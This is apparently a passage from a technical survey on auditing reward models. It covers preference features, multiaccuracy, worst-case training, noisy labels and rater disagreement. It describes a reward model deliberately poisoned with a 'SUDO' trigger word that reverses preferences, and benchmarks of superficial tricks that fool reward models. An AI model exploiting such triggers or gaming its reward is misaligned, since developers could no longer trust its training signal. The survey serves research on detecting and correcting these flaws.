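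The table shows some of the effects. Each figure is the change in a response's predicted win rate when the response has the feature, holding length constant.

| Data set | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
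| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Raters on LMArena mark down refusals, while Anthropic's raters mark down compliance with harmful requests. Training one reward model on both data sets therefore gives it conflicting signals about refusals.

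Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices, which allowed an independent check of the features. A language model checked 5,000 explanations against the four features active in each comparison and found at least one match in 60.4% of cases. With four inactive features chosen at random, the match rate was still 33.3%, so the language model counted loose matches, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

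The refusal feature was the strongest on LMArena. Where its value was high, one response correctly refused a harmful request, and raters overwhelmingly chose the other, which often contained unsafe material. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 comparisons with the strongest values of this feature and trained a reward model on the changed data. It scored 46.2% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, while the same model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy in the other categories stayed within the original model's margin of error.

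Because only the labels changed, this experiment shows that they caused the model's behaviour, but not why people voted as they did. Movva and colleagues warn that their features only correlate with raters' choices, and add that a reward model can learn a feature whether or not that feature influenced the raters.

### Preferences in the labels and errors in the model

The reward model trained on the original LMArena votes was wrong about refusals by the standard of RewardBench 2, but it may have correctly learned the preferences of LMArena's own raters. A feature that predicts the label describes those preferences. To find where the model departs from them, an auditor has to look for features that predict the residual, y − p.

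The two can differ in either direction, as in this invented example:

| Feature | Raters choose the response that has it | Model's average prediction for that response | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Uses jargon | 50% | 65% | −0.15 |
| Uses lists | 70% | 80% | −0.10 |

A regression on the labels picks up refusals and lists but misses jargon, because the raters are indifferent to it. If the regression is run on the residuals instead, it picks up jargon and lists but not refusals, because the reward model has learned exactly how much the raters dislike refusals. A developer who wants fewer unsafe answers would therefore need to change the labels for refusals, but correct the model for jargon, where the labels are fine.

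Requiring the residuals to average zero along every feature means that, for each j,

|E[zⱼ · (y − p)]| ≤ α

This is the multiaccuracy condition, with a feature's value in place of group membership. The condition doesn't depend on which response comes first, because swapping them reverses the sign of both zⱼ and y − p.

An auditor could test the condition with a small change to WIMHF's last step. Instead of predicting the label from the feature alone, the regression would start from the reward model's own score difference:

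p′ = sigmoid(r1 − r2 + βzⱼ)

When the residuals don't average to zero along the feature, the model gives that feature too much or too little weight, and some non-zero β improves the predictions, as with MCGrad's leaves.

Movva and colleagues regress labels rather than residuals, and none of the other methods for describing preferences in words has been tested on residuals either. The idea that WIMHF's features can be used to audit a reward model is therefore inferred from the definitions and has not been tested by experiment. CaLLM comes close because its trees fit residuals, but the components they use have no names.

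The test would need few labels. With 32 features, a Bonferroni correction and 80% power, detecting a 10-point bias takes about 400 comparisons in which the feature distinguishes the responses. If the feature does so in 10% of the data, the auditor needs about 4,000 comparisons in total. But the guarantee is also narrow, because it covers weighted sums of the features but not combinations such as a refusal that also uses jargon, and errors in different confidence bands can still cancel out.

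### Explanations tested by editing the response

Other methods describe what the reward model itself favours. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model propose biases and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, often mistakenly favours responses with redundant spacing and responses with invented content. Few auditors would have thought to test for redundant spacing. They also present evidence that refining candidates over several rounds works better than generating many at once and keeping the best.

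*RewardExplainer* trains a language model to explain why a particular reward model scored one response above another. The explainer first learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. A separate language model then tests each candidate explanation by adding the feature named in it to the lower-scored response, which should raise the score, and removing that feature from the higher-scored response, which should lower the score. Further training teaches the explainer to prefer explanations that pass both tests.

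In one example, the reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored two wrong answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. It gave 4.8 to the answer with worked steps and 2.4 to the one without. Adding steps to the second answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the first lowered its score by 3.6. The edits show that worked steps affect the score even when the answer is wrong.

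The main experiment covered three reward models, with 300 new pairs for each and three explanations per pair. The trained explainers did best, with 38–48% of their explanations passing both tests, depending on the reward model and the size of the explainer. GPT-4o's explanations passed 35–38% of the time, and those from an older method that picks from a fixed list of attributes passed 19–23% of the time.

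Passing is also weaker evidence than it seems. Any change in the right direction counts, however small, so edits that moved scores up or down at random would pass both tests a quarter of the time. An edit can also change more than the named feature. To test whether a reward model gives direct answers higher scores, the editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" to a muddled reply that said cattle have wings, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The added sentence made the reply more accurate as well as more direct.

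To find biases, *RewardExplainer* takes 50 comparisons per reward model and keeps an explanation only if the reward model disagreed with the human choice and both edits had the predicted effect. GPT-5.5 then merges and filters what is left. For RM-Mistral-7B this produced six candidate biases:

- padding that adds length but little content
- formal, expert-sounding language
- repeating details from the user's message
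- adding applications that the user didn't ask about
- more forceful wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

If the model disagreed with people on 30% of the comparisons, the whole list rests on about 15 pairs.

A reward model can disagree with raters on a single pair without being biased. Suppose a model gives responses with worked steps a 0.7 probability of winning, and they win 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated on these comparisons, yet it disagrees with the raters on the other 30%, and editing those pairs would confirm that it rewards worked steps. *RewardExplainer* relies on GPT-5.5 to discard sensible preferences like this one. Averaging the residuals over all comparisons in which only one response has worked steps would instead show whether the model favours worked steps more than the raters do.

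The candidate biases were useful for retraining. For each bias, GPT-4o rewrote rejected responses to include the unwanted feature. The reward model was then retrained on the resulting pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. A control model was trained on the same total amount of data, all of it ordinary preference pairs. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial tricks fool a reward model.

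| Reward model | Original | Ordinary data only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data alone accounts for 60–70% of the improvement. The targeted pairs mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, a second test of bias, where RM-Mistral-7B rose from 69.0% to 74.5% with the targeted pairs but only to 70.1% with ordinary data. Accuracy on a general benchmark changed by less than two points for all three models.

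### Patterns in a benchmark's labels

*UNMASK* was built for text classifiers and writes each suspected pattern as a short piece of code, such as a check for whether a text has more than 300 words. A language model proposes the patterns from batches of examples with the labels hidden. UNMASK then runs the code on every example, tests whether each pattern correlates with a label, and keeps the patterns whose correlation also holds in held-out data.

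On RewardBench 2, the program searched each category separately. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of the stated label with and without the pattern.

| Category | Patterns that held up | Example | Label | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Safety | 61 | Refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information | Chosen | 161 |
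| Mathematics | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Section headings | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Instructions with exact constraints | 0 of 95 | none | none | none |

The search did not use a reward model. Some of these patterns aren't shortcuts. Refusing to reveal personal information is often the correct behaviour, so a good safety test should contain a strong link between refusals and correct answers. The mathematics phrase looks more suspicious, since it has nothing to do with whether the solution is right.

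*UNMASK* also tests whether a model uses a pattern, by editing the pattern out of the text without changing the correct label and measuring how the model's prediction changes. The paper ran this test only on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models fine-tuned as classifiers. In a data set about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, affected neither model. In two sets of film reviews, editing out 13 patterns that predicted the label had no significant effect on BERT. A pattern's strong correlation with preferences in the data is therefore poor evidence that a particular reward model has learned to use that pattern.

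### Sparse autoencoders inside the reward model

An auditor can also train a sparse autoencoder on the reward model's own activations. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to identify features related to safety, then tests these features by using them to corrupt or clean the training data. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score traces to a few features. An earlier attempt, described in the LessWrong post *interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders*, did not find every feature that affected the reward. Its author doubted that the method, as then implemented, could find spurious features across a large data set without supervision.

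A model's own features show what it responds to, but they can be a poor way to find its errors. If the score is a weighted sum of these features and training has fully minimised the logistic loss, the model is already multiaccurate over them on its training data, even if it does badly on groups the features don't capture. An auditor should therefore use new comparisons and preferably an outside embedding.

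*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to detect when a change that shouldn't matter reverses a reward model's choice. It covers two Skywork models, the safety-trained Beaver-7B and a model whose developers had deliberately poisoned 10% of its training data. The test data were 2,312 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic and a set of questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Starting from comparisons that each model got right, the experiments made three kinds of change:

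- **Paraphrases.** GPT-4o reworded the parts of each response that most affected the score, and repeated this until the model's choice flipped.
- **Added phrases.** The better response gained a warning that it might be harmful or misleading, and the worse one gained a statement that it was helpful and safe.
- **A trigger word.** For the poisoned model, the prompt gained the word "SUDO", which its training had linked to reversed preferences.

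A small classifier then tried to tell original pairs from altered ones. Its input was the absolute difference between the two responses' features. On the harmlessness data, its accuracy was as follows, with the range across reward models:

| Change | Sparse features | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 92–95% | 51–56% |
| Added phrases | 94–98% | 69–79% |
| Trigger word | 93% | 54% |

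The advantage over raw activations is large, but the classifier may partly be recognising GPT-4o's style, since GPT-4o rewrote every paraphrased pair and none of the originals. An added warning that an answer may be misleading is information a person might reasonably act on, so a changed preference isn't always a mistake. The classifier was also trained on examples of each change. It detects constructed alterations and doesn't search ordinary comparisons for groups on which the model fails.

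One of the paper's repairs may be more useful for that purpose. It adds a correction, c = w · z + b, to each response's score, where z holds the response's rescaled sparse features and the weights w are learned from altered pairs. On the harmlessness data, this restored the right choice for 81–100% of pairs with added phrases but only 21–65% of paraphrased pairs, and 85–98% of the unaltered pairs stayed correct.

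If a developer instead fitted the weights to ordinary comparisons by minimising the logistic loss, the correction would bring the average residual along every feature to zero. It would also keep a separate score for each response, which reinforcement learning needs and CaLLM's correction of pairs can't provide. This is also an inference, because the paper trains its correction only to undo constructed changes.

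### Turning features into groups

Most of these methods find features of responses, not groups of comparisons. An auditor can turn a feature into a group by selecting the comparisons in which exactly one response has it. The auditor can then put that response first, which doesn't use the label, and measure the average residual directly. Selecting comparisons by the feature's written description is safer than using the autoencoder's values, because the two match only loosely. Movva and colleagues did something similar when they compared data sets. They used a language model to mark which response showed each feature more in 10,000 comparisons from each data set.

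Groups formed this way can be too broad. WIMHF embeds only the responses, so it can separate refusals of medical questions from other refusals only if the topic is clear from the responses. Adding information about the prompt and how it interacts with the response raised the embedding regression's average ranking score only from 0.717 to 0.726, but the gain on HH-RLHF was larger, from 0.647 to 0.674.

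The sustainability feature shows why the prompt matters. Community Alignment's raters disliked responses that emphasised sustainability, although 75% of the raters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model might learn to penalise the topic everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it. If questions about sustainability are rare in the data, the average residual along the feature will stay close to zero and the error will go unnoticed.

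*RewardExplainer* has the same limitation. Its six biases include forceful wording and precise statements of uncertainty, which probably raise scores on different kinds of prompt, but the method doesn't establish which kinds. *UNMASK* can express patterns that depend on the prompt, and its strongest safety pattern combines a type of prompt with a type of response. But its code can't capture differences of meaning or style.

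Combining features would give narrower groups. Pairing 32 features gives 992 groups, counting separately the cases where one response has both features and the cases where each response has one. With about 1,000 groups, detecting a 10-point bias would take roughly 600 labelled comparisons per group, based on the earlier sample-size calculation.

A list of feature combinations, however long, covers only the differences that the features describe. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had language models name 15 dimensions on which responses from language models differ. Together they captured about 6% of the variance in the embeddings, or 14% of what the best possible 15 directions would capture. Much of the remaining variance may not affect what people prefer, since WIMHF's 32 features kept 84% of the predictive signal in the full embeddings. But that signal predicts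 the raters' choices, and a reward model's errors may depend on differences that the raters ignored.

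## What fails when a group is defined only as the worst case

The methods described so far restrict what counts as a group, for example to a fixed class or to coherent clusters. A simpler approach drops these restrictions and lets an adversary, a procedure that maximizes the model's loss, pick any part of the data above a minimum size. If the loss on that part is acceptable, it is acceptable on every group above that size, including groups nobody has thought of. This guarantee is correct, but when labels are noisy, the adversary mostly picks comparisons whose labels disagree with the model by chance.

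### The average loss over the worst fraction

Let α be the share of the data in the smallest group a developer wants to protect, and n the number of comparisons. The adversary gives comparison i a weight qᵢ. The worst-case loss, called the conditional value at risk or CVaR, is

CVaR = max Σ qᵢ · lossᵢ, with Σ qᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1/(αn)

The upper limit stops the adversary from putting all the weight on one comparison. The adversary does best by giving the maximum weight to the αn comparisons with the highest loss, so CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the data. No group that makes up a fraction α or more of the data can have an average loss higher than CVaR.

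The true loss on a bad group can be much lower than the CVaR. In the earlier example, a reward model always gave its favoured response a probability of 0.78. It was right on 7,800 of 10,000 comparisons, but on only 180 of the 400 in a hidden slice. The logistic loss is 0.25 when the model is right and 1.51 when it is wrong, so the average loss is 0.53 over all the data and 0.94 in the slice. The worst 4% of the data consists of 400 of the model's 2,200 mistakes, so the CVaR is 1.51. All the mistakes have the same loss, and only 220 of them are in the slice. If the adversary breaks ties at random, about 40 of the 400 comparisons it picks will come from the slice.

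### Training without group labels

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, wanted to protect users whose group membership a company doesn't record. If a speech recogniser works badly for people with a minority accent, some of them stop using it. The company then has less data from them, and the next version may work even worse. To prevent this, they used distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model on the worst reweighting of the data within a chosen distance of the original. With the distance they chose, training minimises

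E[max(loss − η, 0)²]

Training ignores every example whose loss is below a cut-off η, and squaring gives the largest losses extra influence. The method needs no group labels, but its guarantee requires a lower limit on the size of the smallest group.

*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) replaced the free choice of weights with a second model, the adversary. The adversary takes an example's features and label and outputs a number fᵢ between 0 and 1, which sets the example's weight to 1 + n·fᵢ/Σf. The two models train in turns, the main model to lower the weighted loss and the adversary to raise it. A simple adversary gives similar weights to similar examples with the same label, so it can't pick out isolated errors.

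*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains an ordinary model for a short time, collects the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model with those examples repeated several times. It has no adversary that keeps responding during training. The first stage has to be short because a model trained for longer may make no mistakes on the training examples.

### A thousand coin flips

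Suppose raters choose at random in 1,000 distinct comparisons, each between two equally good responses. The reward model predicts 0.5 for every comparison, which is the best possible prediction.

An unrestricted search for the set with the largest average residual returns the roughly 500 comparisons that the first response won. Each has a residual of +0.5, so the measured error is 50 points. If new raters label the same comparisons, the first response will win about 250 of them, and the error will disappear except for chance variation of about 2 points.

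More data doesn't help. With a million coin flips, the search returns about 500,000 comparisons and reports the same 50-point error. Requiring a rule that uses only the input doesn't help either if any rule is allowed. Since all the comparisons are distinct, a rule could list the texts of the 500 comparisons that the first response won. The problem is that the search picks the rule after seeing the labels, from a class that contains every possible set.

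When a model predicts exactly 0.5 for every comparison, a search based on loss can't single any of them out, because both outcomes have the same loss. But suppose the model gives the higher-scored response a probability of 0.6 in each of 1,000 comparisons, and that response wins 600 of them. The model is perfectly calibrated, yet the 40% of comparisons with the highest loss are the 400 it got wrong. Its accuracy on those 400 is 0%, but it would be about 60% if they were labelled again.

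### Noise looks like a bad group

Hashimoto and colleagues recognised that wrong labels can resemble a minority group, because both produce high losses. They left open whether any method could both protect unknown groups and resist noise.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) measured this problem on COMPAS, a data set on reoffending. Distributionally robust training was less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and on the worst of four groups defined by race or sex, and its accuracy jumped up and down during training. After they removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training examples that an ordinary model fitted worst, robust training became accurate and stable. When they then reversed 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly worse, but robust training became inaccurate and unstable again.

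The first step alone would be weak evidence, since the 1,000 examples could have included people who were labelled correctly but were hard to predict. Reversing labels at random is a clearer test, because the researchers know those labels are wrong.

Preference labels are noisy too. Agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers was low, so many of a reward model's apparent mistakes may be choices that another rater would have reversed. Loss is highest when the model confidently predicts the opposite of the label, so a few careless labels on easy comparisons can have higher loss than examples of a real but moderate bias.

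Zhai and colleagues proposed trimming the data. At each training step, their method discards the fraction ε of a batch with the highest losses and applies the worst-case formula to the rest. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the worst-group accuracy of a hair-colour classifier was 53.9% with ordinary training, 66.4% with CVaR and 72.2% with trimmed CVaR. On a set of online comments, the three figures were 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%.

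Trimming can also discard the group that a developer wants to protect. The smallest group in the CelebA experiment makes up about 0.8% of the data, and the best trimming fraction in one series of tests was 0.5%. A slightly larger fraction could cover every member of that group. The theoretical guarantee is weak for small groups too. It limits the worst group's loss to the larger of two quantities: three times the trimmed worst-case loss, and

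3σ/α · √(ε/(1 − ε))

where σ² is a limit on the average squared loss. For a 4% slice and 1% noise, the second quantity is about 7.5σ, so the guarantee allows the slice to have a very high loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the trimming algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at the simple task of estimating an average from contaminated data.

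### When the robust solution is the ordinary one

Worst-case training can also fail when every label is correct. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves three results about an adversary that can reweight each example separately, within a limit on the total change.

The first problem arises with accuracy, where every mistake counts as 1 and every correct answer as 0, so the worst-case group contains as many mistakes as will fit. On the worst half of the data, a model with an overall error rate of 22% has an error rate of 44%, and a model with an overall rate of 20% has a rate of 40%. In general, the error rate on the worst fraction α of the data is the overall rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 100%. Worst-case accuracy therefore reveals nothing about hidden slices that average accuracy didn't already show, and it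 ranks models in the same order, except that models with a worst-case error rate of 100% tie.

The second result covers training with the logistic loss and several other standard losses. It assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any function, and a smooth measure of how far the adversary has moved the weights. Under these conditions, worst-case training gives the same verdicts as ordinary training wherever the adversary puts any weight, so a reward model trained either way favours the response that most raters prefer.

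The third result applies to finite data and to most models that output a single number, including neural networks. Any solution that worst-case training converges to is also a solution of ordinary training with a loss that penalises large errors more heavily. Worst-case training may therefore make the model more sensitive to outliers without making it more accurate on any real group.

These results concern only which response the model favours, so they don't show that worst-case training is harmless. The model's predicted preference can still change a lot. Suppose the favoured response wins 80% of a large set of comparisons that the model can't tell apart. With α = 0.5, the adversary can double the weight of the 20% that the response loses. Those comparisons count for 40% of the data, and the best prediction falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The model favours the same response but is 20 points under-confident.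 With α = 0.4, the lost comparisons count for 50%, so the prediction falls to 0.5 and the model no longer favours either response. Hu and colleagues' second theorem doesn't cover CVaR, because CVaR's limit on the weights isn't smooth. A method meant to find badly calibrated groups can therefore make a calibrated model miscalibrated everywhere.

### What pooled data can't reveal

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows that inferring hidden groups from the data, then training the model to work well on all of them, can't work in general without further assumptions. The paper considers data pooled from several sources, with no record of which source each example came from. The aim is for the model to rely only on features that directly cause the label, because their relationship with it stays the same in every source.

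Their example has two features, which in the experiments are the shape and colour of a handwritten digit. The pooled data look like this:

| Features that match the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

In data pooled from two sources, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour matches it 85% of the time. These figures could arise in two ways. In the first case, shape determines the label and matches it 75% of the time in both sources, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. In the second case, colour determines the label and matches it 85% of the time in both sources, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other. A model should rely on shape in the first case and colour in the second, but the pooled data are identical,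 so no algorithm can distinguish the two cases from those data alone.

Lin and colleagues built both versions and tested models on new data in which the unstable feature usually pointed to the wrong label:

| Training method | Accuracy when shape is stable | Accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which infers the groups | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Training with the true sources | 66.4% | 84.7% |

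EIIL infers groups from an ordinary model's predictions and assumes that this model has learned the unstable feature. This assumption holds in the first version but not in the second. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) raises a related concern that the first model in *Just Train Twice* may fit the training data so well that its mistakes are no longer informative.

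Extra information about each example, such as when or where it was collected, can replace source labels. Lin and colleagues give two main conditions for this to work. First, the extra information must not help predict the label once the stable features are known. Second, for every unstable feature, it must allow the data to be split into parts between which that feature's relationship with the label differs. Choosing each example's weight freely breaks the first condition, because the weights can encode the label, as they do in the coin-flip search.

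In a test on CelebA, a model predicted whether people were smiling, in data where smiling was linked to gender. Worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with ordinary training. It was the same with one extra variable, such as whether the person looked young, but rose to 63.5% with four variables and 67.3% with seven. A method that knew each person's gender reached 75.0%.

Despite the impossibility result, an auditor can use labelled data to find a group whose residuals average far from zero. But the auditor can't conclude from the same data which features the model ought to ignore. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that, without further assumptions, preference data don't determine which of the hidden factors behind a response are legitimate reasons to prefer it.

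Ng and colleagues prove that either of two kinds of extra information can be enough. One is a measurable stand-in for the bias, such as response length, provided that the legitimate factors are independent of it and the unwanted ones vary enough with it. This option can't find an unknown bias, because the developer has to name the bias first. The other is a set of raters with sufficiently different tastes. Each rater's score must be a weighted sum of hidden factors, and every rater must use all the legitimate factors. No unwanted factor can influence every rater, because if they all favour longer answers, for example, length is indistinguishable from quality. Developers can't confirm these assumptions from comparisons alone.

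### Where worst-case training has helped

Despite these problems, some of the methods have clearly raised accuracy on groups that researchers knew about but didn't identify in the training data. Liu and colleagues tested their method on four data sets in which an irrelevant feature was correlated with the label. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear against water, so an ordinary model often misclassifies waterbirds on land. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

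| Data set | Ordinary training | CVaR | *Just Train Twice* | Training with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 47.2% | 64.4% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 67.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, *Just Train Twice* closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and training with group labels. It lowered average accuracy by 1.5 to 7.6 points.

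The method works even though most of the mistakes it lists come from outside the worst group. In Waterbirds, that group made up 19.1% of the mistakes and 1.2% of the training data. In MultiNLI, it made up 2.2% of the mistakes and 1.0% of the training data. But the lists contained between 67% and 97% of the worst group's members, so repeating the mistakes also repeated most of the group. When Liu and colleagues replaced each listed Waterbirds example with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so the improvement came from the mix of groups rather than the particular examples.

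CVaR probably did less well because its worst fraction of examples changes as the model learns. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of that fraction varied between 1% and 10% during training. Liu and colleagues confirmed that this matters by updating their own list of mistakes during training. Accuracy was 77.1% when they updated the list every 10 passes through the data and 88.6% when they updated it every 50.

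Hashimoto and colleagues tested their method on software that suggests the next word of a tweet, using tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand paid participants tried different versions and said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the software. In a simulation based on their answers, median satisfaction among the minority group was 4.0 out of 5 with robust training, compared with 3.7 with ordinary training, and retention was 85%, compared with 70%.

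Most of these successes depended on group labels at a later stage. Liu and colleagues chose the length of the first stage, the number of repetitions and other settings by measuring worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of *Just Train Twice* fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both scores are below those for ordinary training in the table, although ordinary training was tuned with group labels. The validation set can be small, since about 120 labelled photographs were enough for Waterbirds, but somebody still has to know which groups to label. Zhai and colleagues also used group labels to choose their models. They tried several ways to choose without the labels and found none satisfactory.

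Lahoti and colleagues are an exception because they tuned their method without group labels. They measured the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For the worst group, that chance rose from 0.867 to 0.881 on income data and from 0.790 to 0.798 on law school admissions, but fell from 0.674 to 0.658 on COMPAS. They suspect that noisy labels explain the poor result on COMPAS, where the features also revealed less about people's race.

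These results may not carry over to preference data, because the tests mostly involve questions with a fairly definite answer. A photo of a waterbird on land has one correct label, so a model that gets it wrong has made a mistake. Suppose instead that the longer response wins 65% of some set of comparisons, and a reward model correctly predicts 0.65 for each. *Just Train Twice* treats the 35% that the longer response loses as mistakes. If it includes each of them three times, they outnumber the wins by 105 to 65, and the second model learns to favour the response that usually loses. An adversary that kept updating its weights would stop when the model predicted 0.5, because pushing the model any further would make the other comparisons the worst ones.

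### Proposals for preference data

Recent work has applied worst-case training to preference data, mainly through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains against every distribution within a chosen distance of the observed comparisons. It also describes an earlier method that weights several preference data sets and trains on the worst weighting, so the developer must know the groups.

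*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) limits the adversary much more. It starts from an estimate q of the probability that one response wins, and lets the adversary replace it with any p for which

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ

With q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.01, p can range from 0.76 to 0.84. This limit addresses the coin-flip problem because the adversary can no longer treat a single unlucky vote as certain. But the limit also prevents the adversary from concentrating on one set of comparisons, so it offers no special protection to a hidden slice.

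*TPO* (2026) combines three adversaries that can change the labels, the prompts and the group weights, but the groups themselves must be given. *STaR-DRO* (2026) raises the weights of persistently difficult groups and proposes extending this method to preference data. It warns that such data sets often have few examples per group, so reweighting every group is likely to amplify noise. Both methods are for training models and may well produce better assistants, but an auditor who doesn't yet know the groups would need something else.

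### Restricting the adversary

With fresh labels, an auditor can detect the false alarm in the coin-flip example, but can't recover a real slice that the search has mixed with noise. In the example with 10,000 comparisons, the adversary returned 400 mistakes, about 40 of them from the slice. Suppose the model has a 45% chance of being right on a new label for each comparison in the slice and a 79.4% chance for each of the others. Its accuracy on the returned set would then be about 76%, close to the overall 78%, so the auditor would probably dismiss the finding. The auditor has to restrict the search itself to find the slice.

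The table shows how much a restriction reduces false errors in the data set of 1,000 coin flips if the auditor fixes the clusters and groups before looking at the labels.

| What the search can return | Typical false error |
|---|---|
| Any set of comparisons | 50 points |
| One of 50 clusters of 20 comparisons | 25–30 points |
| One of 1,000 groups of 200 comparisons | about 12 points |
| One named group of 200 comparisons | about 3 points |

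A larger sample reduces the false error in the last three cases but not in the first. Multicalibration works this way, with an adversary that can choose only from a fixed class of groups. The auditor therefore misses any failure that no group in the class approximately describes.

Lahoti and colleagues made a similar trade-off. A linear adversary worked best on their small data sets, and they warn that a more flexible one could fit outliers. But their adversary uses the label as well as the input, so even a linear rule can select all the examples with one outcome. On the income data, it gave high weights to everyone in the rarer, high-income class, including people whom the model classified correctly. This helped balance the classes but wouldn't help an auditor find a group, so an auditor should give the adversary only the input.

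Hu and colleagues restricted the adversary to giving every example in a developer-supplied category the same weight. Under this restriction, their three results no longer apply. In one experiment, a model learned broad topics from newsgroup posts, and the adversary reweighted the narrower topics within them. The worst-case error rate over those narrower topics was 35.6% with ordinary training, 37.8% with an unrestricted adversary and 31.1% with the restricted one. The ordinary error rate rose from 19.0% to 23.3%. On a letter recognition task, the restricted adversary lowered the worst-case rate from 52.1% to 43.0% but raised the ordinary rate from 17.5% to 34.2%. The developer also has to supply the categories, which the worst-case approach was meant to make unnecessary.

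Requiring coherence is a looser restriction. MCSD, the method of Yu and colleagues, selects high-loss examples that are close neighbours, so it tends to leave out mistakes scattered at random. It may also leave out a real failure whose examples lie far apart in the embedding, such as a preference for confident wrong answers on many unrelated topics. But it can still select wrong labels that occur together. In tests on slices where the labels were wrong unusually often, 60.6% of MCSD's ten highest-ranked examples belonged to the true slice, almost the same as for slices that were rare in the training data. Finding such a slice is useful, but you can't tell from its high loss whether the model is wrong, the labels are wrong or, with preference data, the raters disagree.

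## When people disagree about the right answer

All the audits described so far measure how far a reward model's predictions are from the labels. A label records one person's choice, or several people's choices combined, and people often disagree. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied 9,553 bullying comments that five people had each graded for severity. All five chose the same grade for only 4.1% of the comments.

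When raters differ, a predicted preference of 0.6 can describe two situations. Every rater may lean towards the first response and choose it 60% of the time, or 60% of raters may always choose it while the other 40% never do. The prediction is right for the population in both cases, but in the second it is wrong for every individual rater. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* that a developer needs to know whose view applies when people hold opposite views, whereas more evidence may help when everyone is torn.

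### Groups of inputs and groups of people

An auditor searches only groups of inputs. The input does not include the rater, so none of these groups can separate one kind of rater from another.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer detailed responses and 40% prefer brief ones, whatever the topic. They label 1,000 comparisons between a longer and a shorter response, with each comparison assigned to a rater at random. For every comparison, the reward model predicts a 0.6 probability that the rater will prefer the longer response.

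| Raters | Comparisons labelled | Wins for the longer response | Share | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like detail | 600 | 540 | 90% | +0.30 |
| Like brevity | 400 | 60 | 15% | −0.45 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 0 |

The longer response has a 60% chance of winning in every group of inputs, including medical and coding prompts. The model is therefore perfectly multicalibrated over inputs, however rich the class of groups. Yet the first kind of rater agrees with it 90% of the time and the second kind 15% of the time. A better text embedding wouldn't help, because the text contains no information about which kind of rater is voting. An unrestricted worst-case search would pick out the 400 votes for the shorter response, but it would do the same if those votes were noise.

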